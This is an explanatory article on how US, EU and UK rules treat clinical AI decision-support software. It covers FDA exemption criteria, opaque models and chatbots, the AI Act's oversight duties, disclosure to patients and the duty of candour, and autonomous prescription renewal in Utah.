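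A system like the AI Clinician would almost certainly count as a device, because it recommends a specific dose for a patient in shock, when the decision is urgent and more than one option is reasonable. It may also fail the first criterion, since the FDA treats hourly oxygen and heart rate readings as a pattern. The warfarin system has a stronger case for exemption, because it uses separate blood tests and the GP has time to think. It would still have to show the GP the basis of its advice, and show that only one dose was appropriate.

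### Opaque models and language models

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the system, the data used and the results of clinical studies. The software should also identify the patient information it used and point out anything missing or unexpected. The criterion does not require a doctor to understand a model's internal numbers, so an opaque model could in principle meet these conditions.

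In one FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It is not for urgent use, and its label gives its purpose. But the FDA classes it as a device because it does not show the doctor which parts of the record it used, how the training and test cases were distributed across sites and ethnic groups, or which variables most influenced its advice. In another example, the FDA classes a program that ranks depression treatments as a device because it does not provide the full clinical studies or identify which ones best match the patient.

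Language models are harder to classify. The FDA's guidance lists AI techniques among the methods that a developer might describe, so Covington slightly overstates the gap when it calls the guidance silent on AI. But the agency does not explain how it will regulate medical chatbots for clinicians. A chatbot that suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms and blood results resembles one of the FDA's more permissive examples. Yet the FDA also wants recommendations to rest on well-understood and accepted sources, and a clinician cannot be sure that a model based its answer on the guideline it cites. Classification is also difficult because the same chatbot can answer both routine questions about cholesterol and urgent ones about septic shock.

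The exemption from FDA review depends largely on what the developer intends. An exempt product is not necessarily safe, because experiments suggest that doctors often cannot judge advice well even when they can see its basis.

### European and British rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no similar exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa, so an outside body must assess it before it is sold. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A recommender for septic shock would probably be class III.

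The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for medical AI that needs this kind of outside assessment. Developers must design these "high-risk" systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the training, authority and support to do it, and that support would include enough time to check the recommendations.

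These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. On either timetable, a hospital buying a recommender in December 2026 cannot assume that the product meets them.

Great Britain has its own device rules, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. Makers of low-risk devices declare their own compliance, while approved bodies assess medium- and high-risk ones. Since June 2025, manufacturers have also had to have a plan for monitoring devices in use, and to investigate and report serious problems, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) explains.

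The NHS in England adds two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their systems. Both require a hazard log, a safety case and a clinician responsible for safety. Under DCB0160, a hospital cannot rely on the manufacturer's safety case alone. The survey described earlier found that many organisations do not comply.

The MHRA is also reviewing how to regulate AI in healthcare. A national commission has asked for evidence on issues including how manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians should share liability. According to Healthcare Management's *Clinicians 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence claims*, the review was still under way in June 2026, and the health department said that month that NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS, was drafting guidance on AI liability.

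### What patients must be told

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that before treatment a doctor must tell a patient about reasonable alternatives and the risks that matter to that patient. The case was not about AI, and it does not clearly require a doctor to mention that software suggested a dose. The doctor would have a stronger reason to mention it if the software was known to be less reliable for similar patients, or if it ranked treatments by a goal the patient might not share.

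Some American states have rules about telling patients when AI is used. Texas requires health professionals to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, including for recommendations based on the patient's record. California requires a notice on messages that generative AI has written about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them.

After serious harm, healthcare providers in England have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to apologise to the patient and give a truthful account of the known facts. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* that opaque systems can undermine this duty. In their invented case, an AI system rates the sepsis risk of a 58-year-old woman in an emergency department as low, and staff see other patients first. She goes into septic shock.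 The system gave a lot of weight to heart rate, which her beta-blocker had lowered. The hospital cannot find out why the system discounted her confusion, and the supplier refuses to disclose how the model works.

Ibrahim and Hudson distinguish ordinary medical uncertainty, which investigation might reduce, from a system whose design prevents explanation. For high-risk systems, they want an account of the main features behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the model's reliability for similar patients.

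The hospital in their example can meet its legal duty even though the system is opaque. It can tell the woman that a computer rated her risk too low, that her medicine probably contributed, that staff delayed her care as a result, and that it does not know why the system ignored her confusion. That account would be honest, though she might reasonably find it inadequate. To give it, the hospital needs a record of what the system received, what it recommended and which version was running. The hospital could agree to buy the system only if the supplier provides such records.

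### Renewing medicines without a clinician

All these rules become harder to apply when no clinician reviews the decision. In January 2026, Utah announced a scheme that lets a system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. The scheme covers about 190 common medicines and excludes controlled drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system can act alone.

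Renewing a medicine is easier than choosing one, because a clinician has already decided that the patient should take it. A renewal can still be wrong if the patient's condition has changed, as the woman's had after her stomach upset. Even if the physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

The FDA's exemption covers only software that advises a health professional, so it does not cover a system that issues prescription renewals itself. Covington notes that the January guidance does not address AI-generated renewals. A patient harmed by such a renewal would have no reviewing doctor to sue. Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance for its system, so a patient might be able to claim against the company. But no court has yet decided whether to judge such a system by the standard of a careful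 doctor or as a product.
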